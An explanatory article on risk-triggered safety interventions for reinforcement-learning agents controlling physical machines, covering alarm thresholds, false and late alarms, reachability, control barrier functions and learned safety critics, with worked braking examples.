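# Risk perception as a trigger for safety interventions in learning agents: thresholds, estimation and the cost of false alarms

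## What does it mean for an agent to perceive risk and act on it?

A learning agent is a computer program that improves its choice of actions by trying them and recording what follows. Some of these agents control machines that can hurt people or break, such as robot arms, cars and aircraft. A common safeguard is a monitor, a second component that estimates at every step how close the agent is to danger and hands control to a safer controller when the estimate passes a set limit. Such monitors are older than learning agents, and fighter jets with human pilots also use them. The theory behind them comes from radar, control engineering and machine learning.

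### Learning by trial and error

The usual mathematical setting is reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end (success, failure or a time limit). Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total future reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

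An agent that starts with no knowledge has to find out which actions earn reward by taking some that don't. A standard method usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most such methods ignore the risk of the actions they select, and that random exploration can end in damage or injury. An error in a simulator wastes one episode, but an error on a physical machine may do much more harm, and no reset can undo an injury to a bystander. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give a milder example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the carton tips over, someone has to clean up the spill before the robot can continue learning.

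A policy with a high average return can still have a bad worst case. García and Fernández reproduce a small example in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another returns 310 every time (leaving out a small term common to both). An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy, accepting the risk of a much lower return for one extra point on average. That risk is harmless if a return of 44 means a slow delivery, but it isn't worth taking for one point if 44 means a crashed helicopter.

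### The monitor loop

With a monitor in place, the policy that does the job, the task policy, only proposes an action. The monitor takes the present state, and usually the proposed action as well, and computes a risk score: a number for how dangerous the two are together. It then compares the score with a threshold. In symbols, with state s, proposed action a, risk score r and threshold ε:

- if r(s, a) ≤ ε, the machine executes a;
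- if r(s, a) > ε, the monitor raises an alarm and a backup policy, a controller that aims only at safety, supplies the action.

The environment changes state and the loop repeats. Thananjeyan and colleagues use this rule. Their risk score comes from a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the discounted chance of a future violation. Their backup is also learned, which makes it a recovery policy. Other designs apply the same logic with the sign reversed, computing a safety margin that shrinks as danger grows and raising the alarm when it gets too small.

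Besides replacing the action, a system can intervene by stopping the machine, adjusting the action slightly or calling a person. It also needs a rule for giving control back. Some designs return control as soon as the alarm condition clears, while others keep it until the machine reaches a particular configuration or an operator approves.

A safety filter is a component that lets safe actions through and alters unsafe ones. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides it into a monitor and an intervention mechanism. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) counts the backup policy as a separate part. That division is more useful here because a filter with an excellent monitor can still fail if its backup policy is poor.

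In this setting, "perception" means only that the monitor calculates a risk score from sensor readings and a proposed action. Unlike human risk perception, in which worry and dread play a part, this calculation doesn't require the agent to feel anything. The agent's task policy may not even have any information about risk.

That independence first attracted control engineers to the scheme, which they call run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes its best-known success. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since autumn 2014, rolled the wings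 level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The main controller in that case was a human, but the filter would have worked the same way with a neural network. Engineers can therefore verify a small, simple safety component instead of the complicated controller, and they need not repeat the work each time the controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the filter is meant to increase confidence in safety, and that designers still need some confidence in the main controller.

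### Harm now and harm to come

A check for damage would find none on a car that is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour, but the crash is already unavoidable. Braking at one g, roughly what good tyres manage on a dry road, the car would need about 330 feet to stop, and it will reach the wall in under a fiftieth of a second.

Hobbs and colleagues use the car to distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which no harm is happening now, so the car stays in it until impact. The safe set contains the states from which an available controller can still avoid harm for all future time, and the car left it hundreds of feet before the wall. Similarly, two aircraft required to stay 30 metres apart are in the constraint set at 31 metres, but they are outside the safe set if they are closing too fast for either to turn away in time.

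A useful risk score has to measure how close the machine is to the edge of the safe set. This requires predicting the machine's behavior, either with a model of it or by learning from past runs. A monitor that checks only the constraint set raises its alarm once the harm has happened.

The safe set also depends on the controller. A car's safe set grows with better brakes and shrinks if the driver freezes. Stopping safely is harder for a walking robot than for a car, since freezing mid-stride can itself cause a fall. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore defines safety relative to a particular stopping controller, and trains a monitor to predict whether that controller can still bring the robot to a safe stop. A system with a weak backup controller can still be safe if the monitor accurately predicts what the backup can do. However, as *Human-AI Safety*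 (2024) explains, a filter with an ineffective backup has to intervene often and confine the agent to a smaller region.

Whether a robot can recover from a given state can depend on which backup responses are available. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 simulated runs in which a robot arm's policy had failed its task, testing saved moments from each run to see whether the robot still had roughly an even chance or better of finishing. When the only option was to let the policy continue, 14 of the runs contained such a moment. Adding a short scripted manoeuvre as a second option (freeze, release the object if need be, draw back, resume) raised the number to 34. In other settings, the script lowered the chance of recovery. The failures were tasks still unfinished at a time limit, not accidents, so the numbers don't carry over directly to collisions.

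### The outcomes of an alarm

The terms for alarm errors come from detection theory, which radar researchers largely developed in the 1940s and 1950s. A radar operator looks at a noisy screen and decides whether an aircraft is there. The decision has four possible outcomes: a correct alarm, a false alarm, a missed detection and a correct silence. The theory separates how well the detector tells aircraft from noise, which depends on the equipment and the signal, from how readily it reports an aircraft. Moving the threshold changes only how readily it reports, so it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. How well the detector tells aircraft from noise determines how much one error rises for a given reduction in the other. Where the threshold should be depends on how much harm each error does.

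Unlike radar of this kind, which detects something already present, a safety monitor must predict something that has not happened yet, and its alarm is useful only while there is time to respond. Winder and Kuchar's *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance* (2000) examines this problem in a proposed warning system for aircraft landing side by side. When a neighbouring aircraft strays from its path, the system alerts the pilot, who flies a practised escape manoeuvre. The paper sorts the results into six outcomes, given here in more general terms.

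| Outcome | Would harm follow without an alarm? | Is there an alarm? | Does harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct silence | No | No | No |
| Correct alarm | Yes | Yes | No |
| False alarm, no harm done | No | Yes | No |
| False alarm that causes harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missed detection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Late alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four-way table does not separate late alarms from timely ones. If the monitor predicts harm and harm follows, the table counts the alarm as correct, even if it came too late for the backup policy to prevent the harm. An alarm can also come earlier than necessary, which is one form of what engineers call a nuisance intervention.

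Late alarms are common enough to distort comparisons between monitors. *ReAP* (2026) measured the time between the first alarm and the onset of failure for several robot monitors. FIPER had better balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs) than SAFE-LSTM, but its alarms came late. SAFE-LSTM gave earlier warnings but caught a limited share of the failures. A vision-language model estimated the onset times from sampled video frames, so they are approximate. Even an alarm that comes shortly before onset may be too late for a slow backup.

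Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that, in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The monitor's score had crossed the threshold, but the robot hit the obstacle anyway. Either the alarm came too late for any controller or the recovery policy was too weak, and we can't tell which from the count alone. They find the result encouraging because the same alarm could summon a human supervisor, but this would help only if the supervisor had time to act.

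The unnecessary alarms in the fourth row of the table can cause accidents as well as annoyance. In Winder and Kuchar's simulations, an aircraft avoiding a false threat sometimes flew into a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The frequency of these collisions depended heavily on the manoeuvre. With runways 2,500 feet apart and a pilot reaction time of two seconds, false alarms during a neighbouring aircraft's deviation were about 40 times as likely to cause a collision when the pilot only climbed as when the pilot climbed and turned away.

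### The alternative nobody observes

We can answer the last two of the three questions at the head of the table from a log of real operation. We can't answer the first, what would have happened without the alarm, because the intervention changed what happened. Winder and Kuchar give this as the reason false alarms are so hard to confirm in practice in the companion report *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (2000).

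Suppose an alarm halts a robot arm near a person's hand and nobody gets hurt. The halt may have prevented an injury, or the arm may have been about to stop short anyway. In both cases, the record shows an alarm and no harm. An alarm followed by harm is also ambiguous, because the alarm may have come too late, or it may have been false and triggered a halt that caused the accident. Running the monitor silently with the intervention switched off would show which alarms were right, but it would allow the harm whenever one was.

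People use their own judgement to decide whether an alert is correct. Winder and Kuchar propose a separate category for alerts that an operator believes to be wrong, because a pilot may dismiss a necessary alert as false, and that belief erodes trust in the system even though the alert was necessary.

Simulation can show whether an intervention was needed. In the runway study, whenever an alert triggered an escape manoeuvre, the program also simulated the original flight path to its end and recorded whether the alert had been necessary. It did this across 36,270 encounters for each runway spacing. However, the results depend on the simulator's assumptions. The deviations were educated guesses, because no records existed of pilots straying during this kind of satellite-guided approach.

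Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues apply the same idea to learned robot policies. They save the complete state of the simulator and the policy at regular points, then restore it and rerun the future under different responses, 128,340 times in total. Before trusting any comparison, they switch off the random disturbances and check that a restored run repeats the original. With the disturbances on, runs from the same state can end differently, so whether harm would have followed is a matter of probability. If the real risk is 30 per cent, an alarm will look false seven times in ten, even though it may have been right to raise it every time.

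### Triggers, penalties and average limits

Using a risk score to trigger interventions is only one way to make a learning agent more careful. The safe reinforcement learning methods that García and Fernández survey either change what the agent optimises or change how it explores. A risk trigger changes how the agent explores, while the methods people most often confuse with it change what the agent optimises.

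The simplest of these subtracts a penalty from the reward. The agent trains on R − λC, where R is the ordinary reward, C is 1 in a state that violates a constraint and 0 elsewhere, and λ is the weight given to a violation. The agent learns to avoid violations because they lower its score, but it has to commit some before it can learn from the penalty, and nothing blocks a particular bad action while it learns. The weight is also hard to set. If it is too low, the agent can still score higher by violating the constraint, and if it is too high, the agent may hardly act.

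A constraint on average cost replaces the chosen penalty weight λ with a limit, so the agent maximises its return while keeping expected cost below some bound. A common method adjusts λ during training until the average cost meets the bound, so in practice the constraint often amounts to a penalty whose weight is set automatically. The bound applies across episodes. If it allows one crash per hundred episodes, a policy that crashes in exactly one of every hundred satisfies it, and the constraint alone does not identify that episode in time to prevent the crash. A trigger decides whether to intervene on a particular action in a particular state, and it can do so after training has ended.

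A method can use both a constraint on risk and a trigger. Thananjeyan and colleagues state their goal as a constrained problem, maximizing return while keeping predicted risk below ε, and then pursue it with a trigger. One of the methods they compare against combines a constraint with a filter that rejects actions whose risk score is too high.

The comparison is still informative about the mechanism, because four of the five rival safety methods used the same pre-trained safety critic and differed in what they did with its output. In six simulated tasks, using the critic to switch policies gave a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot the ratio was about three times as high, though that test had only three runs per method and only one constrained rival. This ratio can also favour a cautious system that gets less done. In one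 simulated task, which involved lifting a block out of a cluster while a moving obstacle swept through the workspace, the system that switched policies completed fewer extractions than the best rival.

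## How can an agent compute its distance from danger when it has a model?

Engineers know the equations of motion of many machines, at least approximately. A monitor that uses these equations as a model can calculate whether a machine can still avoid harm, without needing to learn this from crashes. The easiest case to follow is a vehicle driving straight at a wall.

The vehicle is travelling at v = 10 m/s and can brake at a = 5 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 10 m to stop once the brakes engage. If 0.2 s pass between the alarm and the first braking force, it travels another 2 m at 10 m/s, for a total of 12 m. At 15 m from the wall it has 3 m to spare, which it covers in 0.3 s. The alarm must come within that time for the vehicle to stop before the wall.

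Distance d and speed v fully describe this vehicle's state, so each state is a point on a graph with distance on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis. The constraint set is every point with d ≥ 0. The safe set is the part of the constraint set on or below the curve v = √(2ad), the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within distance d. The delay lowers the curve slightly.

| Speed | Distance needed, no delay | Distance needed, 0.2 s delay |
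|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12 m |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 25.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 44 m |

A vehicle that holds its speed moves left along a horizontal line. At 10 m/s, that line meets the delayed curve at 12 m. Hobbs and colleagues draw the same diagram and call the states above the curve inevitable collision states.

To find out which side of the curve the vehicle is on, engineers can work out the whole safe set beforehand, or the monitor can simulate an emergency stop at every step.

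### Computing the set in advance

A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some available control keeps the machine inside forever. The largest control-invariant set within the constraint set is the viability kernel. For the vehicle without delay, the kernel is the region under the curve. A smaller control-invariant set is also safe, but a monitor that uses one will intervene unnecessarily in some states. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the usual methods for finding control-invariant sets can produce sets far smaller than the kernel.

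Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the kernel and a value V for every state. It starts from a safety function ℓ, which is positive where no harm is happening and negative where it is. Here ℓ is the distance to the wall. V is the lowest ℓ that the machine will reach if its controller does the best it can from now on. For the vehicle, leaving out the delay, V = d − v²/2a, which is the gap that remains after an emergency stop. At 15 m and 10 m/s, V is 5 m. A monitor can use V directly as its safety margin.

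Most machines have no such neat formula, so a computer has to find V step by step. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation that V must satisfy, written here with ℓ for the safety function:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

In this equation, s′ is the state that follows s after action a. The smallest distance occurs either now or later, so V is the smaller of the present distance ℓ and the largest V the controller can reach with its next action. For example, suppose a vehicle is 15 m away and moving at 10 m/s, and the time step is 0.1 s. Full braking brings it to 14.025 m and 9.5 m/s, where V is still 5 m. Holding the speed brings it to 14 m, where V is 4 m, and accelerating at 5 m/s² reduces V to 2.95 m. The largest of these values, 5 m, is less than the present distance of 15 m, so V is 5 m. A solver can start with V = ℓ at every point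 of a grid and repeat this update until the values converge.

*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains that no certificate for the model is less conservative than the resulting one, because every control-invariant set lies inside the region where V is zero or more.

The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each dimension, the vehicle needs 10,000 points, a machine with four state variables needs 100 million, and one with six needs a trillion. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit for grids at typically fewer than six dimensions, and a model of a small drone can have 12 or 13. Below the limit the method is convenient, because V is computed before the machine moves and the monitor only has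 to look it up.

### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

A monitor can test a single state without a map of the safe set by simulating the emergency stop from that state and checking whether the vehicle hits the wall. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three filters built on this idea. Each needs a backup policy, a time horizon for the simulation and a terminal set, which is a group of states where the machine can safely stay indefinitely. For the vehicle, the terminal set is standing still in front of the wall. An aeroplane can't stand still, so its designers may use a circle that it can fly indefinitely, and a spacecraft can use a safe orbit.

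Model predictive shielding is a filter that simulates the task policy for one control step and the backup policy after that. It accepts the task policy's action if the simulated path stays in the constraint set and ends in the terminal set. Suppose the filter runs every 0.1 s while the task policy holds the vehicle at 10 m/s. At 15 m from the wall, another step leaves 14 m, more than the 12 m needed to stop, so the filter accepts the action. It accepts again at 14 m and 13 m, but at 12 m another step would leave only 11 m, so the backup policy brakes. The three accepted steps make up the 0.3 s from before. The vehicle stops with its bumper touching the wall, so a real design would add a buffer. Auto GCAS, the fighter jets' ground-collision system, uses a simulated escape in much the same way.

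Simulating one path is computationally feasible even for a machine with many state variables. If a new obstacle appears, the monitor adds it to the next simulation, whereas a precomputed set may have to be recomputed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the method also suits learned controllers, because the backup policy itself needs no proof of safety. The monitor checks each escape path before relying on it. If the policy fails to produce a new valid path, the machine can follow the last valid one to the terminal set.

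The horizon has to be long enough for the vehicle to stop. One second of braking slows the vehicle by only 5 m/s, so with a one-second horizon, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would fail the check even 100 m from the wall, because the simulation would end before it had stopped. A two-second horizon fixes that, but it takes more computation and increases exposure to errors in the model. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the predicted stopping distance from 10 m/s is 2.5 m too short. From 20 m/s, the simulation runs for twice as long and the prediction is 10 m too short. The simulation also checks the vehicle's position only at separate moments, so at 10 m/s and ten checks a second, it could miss a thin post that lies between two checked positions.

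Kim and colleagues point out that the check can fail even when the task policy would have been safe, because it tests the backup manoeuvre. Suppose the vehicle is already steering around the end of the wall. Braking now would slide it into the wall, but in another second it will be past and able to stop easily. Model predictive shielding looks only one control step ahead before the simulated braking, so it intervenes. A filter called gatekeeper tries many switching times and would find that braking a second later works. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the task policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and it may do so in others.

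### Control barrier functions

With a bare yes-or-no test, the vehicle can hold full speed up to the boundary and then has to brake as hard as possible. A control barrier function makes the response gradual by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. It is a function h(x) that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. From every state in the set, some available control must satisfy

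dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive gain. (The general form replaces γh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) At the boundary h is zero, so the condition forbids any further fall and the machine can't leave. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. At each moment the filter applies whichever permitted control is closest to the one the task policy asked for.

Distance alone won't do as h. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't depend on how hard the vehicle brakes at that instant, so the condition gives the filter nothing to adjust. The gap after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/2a, works. If the vehicle brakes at a rate b, then

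dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a)

At 10 m/s with no braking, h falls by 10 m every second. With full braking it stays constant. Putting this into the condition gives the least braking that the filter will allow:

b ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

While γh is larger than v, the right-hand side is negative and the filter does not affect a vehicle holding its speed. The filter begins to act when h drops below v/γ, so at a given speed only the gain γ determines how early it acts. With a delay, the filter must apply the condition to the vehicle's predicted state 0.2 s later, which adds 2 m to the threshold at this speed.

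| Gain γ (per second) | Braking starts at, no delay | Braking starts at, 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 22 m |
| 2 | 15 m | 17 m |
| 5 | 12 m | 14 m |
| 10 | 11 m | 13 m |

Without the delay, a filter with γ = 2 starts braking very lightly at 15 m, reaching about 3 m/s² after half a second and 4 m/s² after one second. With γ = 10, it starts braking at 11 m and exceeds 3 m/s² within about a tenth of a second. Mathematically, both are equally safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe the choice as between a gradual response deep inside the safe set and an abrupt one near its edge.

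A digital controller limits how high the gain γ can be set. If the controller updates ten times a second, h can fall by 1 m between updates when the vehicle isn't braking. With γ = 20, the filter would allow the vehicle to continue without braking at h = 0.6 m, and the vehicle would be outside the safe set by the next update.

For a complicated machine, the hard part is finding a valid h. The backup control barrier function, the remaining filter in Kim and colleagues' review, sets h to the smallest margin along the simulated backup manoeuvre. The filter then adjusts the task policy's action just enough to keep that margin from shrinking too fast, without having to execute the manoeuvre.

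### Allowing for errors in the model and the sensors

So far the vehicle has had perfect brakes and sensors. One way to allow for errors is to bound each error and plan for the worst combination. The table shows how this affects the alarm at 10 m/s. Each row adds to or widens the bounds in the row above.

| Errors the bound allows for | Alarm distance | Time left at a reading of 15 m |
|---|---|---|
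| None | 12.0 m | 0.30 s |
| Distance reading wrong by up to 0.5 m | 12.5 m | 0.25 s |
| Also, braking as weak as 4.5 m/s² | 13.6 m | 0.14 s |
| Braking as weak as 4 m/s² | 15.0 m | None |
| Also, speed reading wrong by up to 0.5 m/s | 16.4 m | Alarm due 0.14 s earlier |

A half-metre sensor error and brakes a fifth weaker than expected would together use up the whole 0.3 s. If the distance reading is exact and the brakes are as strong as expected, the vehicle stops 3 m short of the wall, as it will on every dry day.

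All three methods can account for such bounds. In reachability, the value function becomes the outcome of a game in which the controller acts to keep ℓ high and a disturbance, within its bound, acts to lower it. For a barrier function, the condition on dh/dt has to hold for every disturbance in the bound. Hobbs and colleagues show that checking the corners is enough when the bound is a box or a similar flat-sided shape. A simulated backup has to cover a tube of possible paths, which the monitor usually approximates with a larger, simpler shape. This keeps the check safe but again makes the alarm go off earlier.

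The other way is to accept a small probability of violation. Suppose the distance the vehicle needs, sensor error included, follows a bell curve centred on 12 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. To keep the chance of a crash at 5 per cent, the alarm has to come at 13.6 m. A limit of 1 per cent moves it to 14.3 m and a limit of 0.1 per cent to 15.1 m. If the standard deviation is 2 m, the 1 per cent limit requires an alarm at 16.7 m. A bell curve has no maximum, so a designer who wants a hard bound has to choose a point at which to cut it off.

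Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, applied this idea to learned models. They trained several neural networks to predict a robot's next state, each as a bell curve, and used them to sample many possible futures. Their planner estimated the probability that the robot would be in a forbidden region at each future time step, and heavily penalised plans in which that probability exceeded a limit δ. They also separated noise, which more data can't remove, from disagreement between the networks' predictions, which signals a lack of data. On a road, patchy grip would be noise, while rain would show up as disagreement if the networks had trained only on dry days. Because the limit applies to each time step separately, a δ of 1 per cent could allow a total risk of up to 20 per cent over 20 steps.

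Both kinds of margin depend on assumptions that the monitor can't check by calculation. The machine must start inside the safe set, the brakes must work when needed, and the computation must finish in time. Above all, real conditions must stay within the assumed bound or follow the assumed distribution. Suppose the designer allowed for braking as weak as 4 m/s², but the road is icy and the vehicle gets only 2 m/s². The alarm comes at 15 m, as designed. The vehicle travels 2 m before the brakes engage, has 13 m left, and hits the wall at 6.9 m/s. The proof was correct, but as Hobbs and colleagues stress, a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real machine departs significantly from that model.

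### Learning the value function or the barrier

Because grids fail beyond about five dimensions, researchers have turned to neural networks fitted to sampled states. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach on a four-legged robot that ran at up to 3.1 m/s. The researchers trained a value network in simulation to predict whether the robot's fast running policy would reach its goal without a collision. When the prediction crossed a threshold slightly on the safe side of zero, a recovery policy took over. The network predicts whether this particular policy will fail, whereas V measures whether any policy could avoid failure. Predicting the running policy's failure suits a trigger, since the recovery policy may still be able to avoid a collision when the running policy can't. However, there is no proof that the network is right about any given state.

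For small systems, it is possible to prove after training that a neural network satisfies the barrier condition. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into small regions and calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output and slope in each. If the limits show that the condition holds throughout a region, that region is verified. If they are too loose to tell, the program splits the region and tries again. All six test networks passed. On the two cases that an older solver could finish, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the older one took 635 and 1,820. The proof gives the strongest form of the guarantee because it covers every state of the model. But the benchmarks had only two to four dimensions, and the hardest took 2,147 seconds and about three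 million regions on a modest desktop computer.

In higher dimensions, only a statistical guarantee remains. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats a learned safe set as only a candidate, because network errors can place states in it from which failure is unavoidable. The method therefore estimates an error bound δ from tests and counts a state as safe only if its learned value exceeds δ. For the vehicle, this would mean braking when the predicted gap falls to δ metres instead of zero. The method then guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the probability of a violation from a state in the reduced set is below a chosen limit.

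*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin et al., 2026) scales learned value functions to as many as 80 dimensions. The method trains backwards from the final moment in short time windows, freezing each window before training on the preceding one. To choose training actions, it compares the values that result from pushing each control fully in either direction, like the 5 m for braking and 2.95 m for accelerating. The number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of controls and disturbances.

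In a simulated task where a drone with a 13-dimensional state flies through a gate, no part of the safe sets produced by two rival methods, one of them the 2025 method, passed the statistical check. The rival based on reinforcement learning classed 68 per cent of all states as safe, but its policy succeeded from none of the sampled states. Feng and colleagues' value function classed 3.7 per cent as safe, and almost all of that region passed a test allowing at most 1 per cent violations, with a one-in-ten-billion chance that the test was wrong. The safe region is small partly because no controller could succeed from most random starting states, where gravity soon pulls the drone past its speed limit.

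A policy that passes the test can still cause crashes. In another simulated task, two cars had to take turns through a narrow gap. The learned policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs from ordinary starting positions, and the entire region of such positions passed the 1 per cent test. The 1 per cent limit also applies to states drawn at random, whereas a safety filter lets the task policy repeatedly push the machine to the edge of the safe set. If the network's errors cluster near that edge, the machine will meet them more often than the test indicates. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) raises the related problem that a predicted region may contain the next outcome with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of places the system could reach.

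Feng and colleagues also tested their filter on a small radio-controlled car, where differences from the simulator and a delay of about 50 ms introduced further errors. They had trained the value function against simulated sideways drift and weakened controls, and they set the assumed strength of these disturbances high enough to cover the mismatch. The filtered car completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at an average of 1.07 m/s, while the unfiltered car crashed three times on its first lap. A violation rate certified in simulation doesn't apply to a real car with different tyres and delays, so the evidence for the filter on that car comes from those ten laps.

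## How can an agent learn to predict danger from experience?

A robot that pulls a block out of a cluster would need a model of how every block slides and tips for any of these calculations, and few engineers have one. Recognising the harm afterwards is much easier, because a tilt reading shows that a block has toppled. A safety critic learns from a history of states and actions in which each state with a violation is marked, and it learns to give a high risk score to the actions that led to those states.

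*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method that trains such a critic. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) uses nearly the same critic and adds a recovery policy.

### The safety critic equation

Let c be 1 if the present state violates a constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that an episode ends at its first violation. If c is 1, the harm has happened and the score should be 1. If c is 0, any harm lies in the future, so the score should equal the average score at the next step, reduced a little because the harm is one step further off. Together these give

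Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ_risk is a discount between 0 and 1. Applying the equation repeatedly from a state with no violation gives a score equal to the chance of a violation one step from now times γ_risk, plus the chance of a violation two steps from now times γ_risk², and so on.

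The critic is a neural network trained on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the value of c. For each transition, the training program works out the right-hand side of the equation and adjusts the network to bring its output closer to that target. The estimate for the next state comes from a slowly changing copy of the network, so that the targets don't jump with every adjustment.

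High scores spread backwards from the violations. With γ = 0.8, the network first learns that a toppled block scores 1, then that an action certain to topple it scores 0.8 and the action before that scores 0.64. Nobody has to label the earlier states as dangerous, which is the advantage over a classifier that learns only whether each state is a violation.

### Danger under one particular policy

A safety critic's score depends on the current policy, because a′ in the equation is the action that policy would take. Stepping onto a narrow bridge gets a low score if the robot's policy has a steady gait and will probably get it across, but a high score if the policy still stumbles at random and will probably fall. Unlike the value V from reachability, the critic can therefore give a high score to a state from which a better controller would escape unharmed.

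The choice of training data therefore affects the score. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic trained on an agent's entire history overestimates risk, because early in training even cautious actions are followed by random ones. They instead train the critic on data from a policy that already rejects actions above the threshold. Thananjeyan and colleagues similarly train on the actions the agent executes, including those of the recovery policy. Their score estimates the chance of harm if the agent takes a given action and the monitor keeps working afterwards. As the recovery policy improves, the score for a given state should fall, and a fixed threshold will then trigger the alarm later.

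Before the agent starts its task, the only data may come from a policy that crashes on purpose. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note in *MESA* that a critic trained on this data starts out pessimistic, because it predicts what that policy would do. They consider this desirable. The critic blocks many actions at first and fewer as it learns from the task policy.

### How far ahead the score reaches

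A violation that is certain to happen in k steps has a score of γ^k. The alarm sounds when this score exceeds the threshold ε, so the warning distance is the largest whole number k for which γ^k > ε. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, that is five steps. A violation that is only probable has to be nearer to trigger the alarm.

| Steps until the violation | Score if it is certain | Probability needed for an alarm |
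|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.26 | No alarm even if certain |

The score equals the probability of a future violation only if γ is 1, so this monitor's threshold of 0.3 does not limit the chance of harm to 30 per cent. The monitor would allow an action with a one-in-three chance of a crash at the next step, or one that made a crash certain in six steps.

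The vehicle in the earlier example needs 12 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the critic has trained on a policy that holds its speed, and a step lasts 0.1 s, the alarm comes 5 m from the wall. The vehicle covers 2 m before the brakes engage and hits the wall at 8.4 m/s. To get the alarm at 12 m, the designer could raise γ to about 0.905 or lower the threshold to just under 0.069. The alarm distance depends on γ, the threshold and the step length together, so none of them can be interpreted alone.

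Srinivasan and colleagues showed the effect of the threshold in a simulated task with a bridge between two lava pits and a longer path around them. At a threshold of 0.05 the agent took the longer path, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge, even though random noise disturbed its steps. SQRL samples several actions from the task policy, discards those with risk scores above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the sampled action with the lowest score, since it has no separate backup policy.

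In SQRL, the agent first practises an easier version of its task, where failures are tolerable, and then learns the harder version with the critic in place. During practice it picks actions just under the risk threshold to collect data near the boundary. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s fell in about 5 per cent of episodes while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, and an agent without a critic fell about three times as often. In a task where a robot hand turned a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than the other methods tested but turned it less well than the agent without a critic.

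Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the method keeps risk below the threshold if the critic is exactly right and a safe action exists in every state where nothing has gone wrong yet. The second assumption fails for almost any machine with momentum. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

### Recovery RL's design and tests

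In Recovery RL, the task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's score. Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. The model-free version is a network that outputs the action with the lowest score. The model-based version learns to predict the next state and searches for a sequence of actions with the lowest total score. Both recovery policies, like the critic, train on earlier data before the task begins and continue to learn during it. (The task policy's training data record the action it proposed, even when the machine executed another.)

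For the simulated tasks with walls or obstacles, the researchers generated the earlier data by starting the agent at random places and driving it into the nearest obstacle. For the tasks with blocks, they guided the gripper towards the target and added noise once it was close, so it often knocked something over. Violations made up 2 to 17 per cent of the recorded states.

The six simulated tasks were two open spaces with obstacles, a maze, a second maze that the agent saw only through images, and two versions of Object Extraction. In both versions, a gripper had to lift a red block out of a cluster without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. One version also included a moving arm. In the physical task, a da Vinci surgical research robot working from 48-by-64-pixel images had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles.

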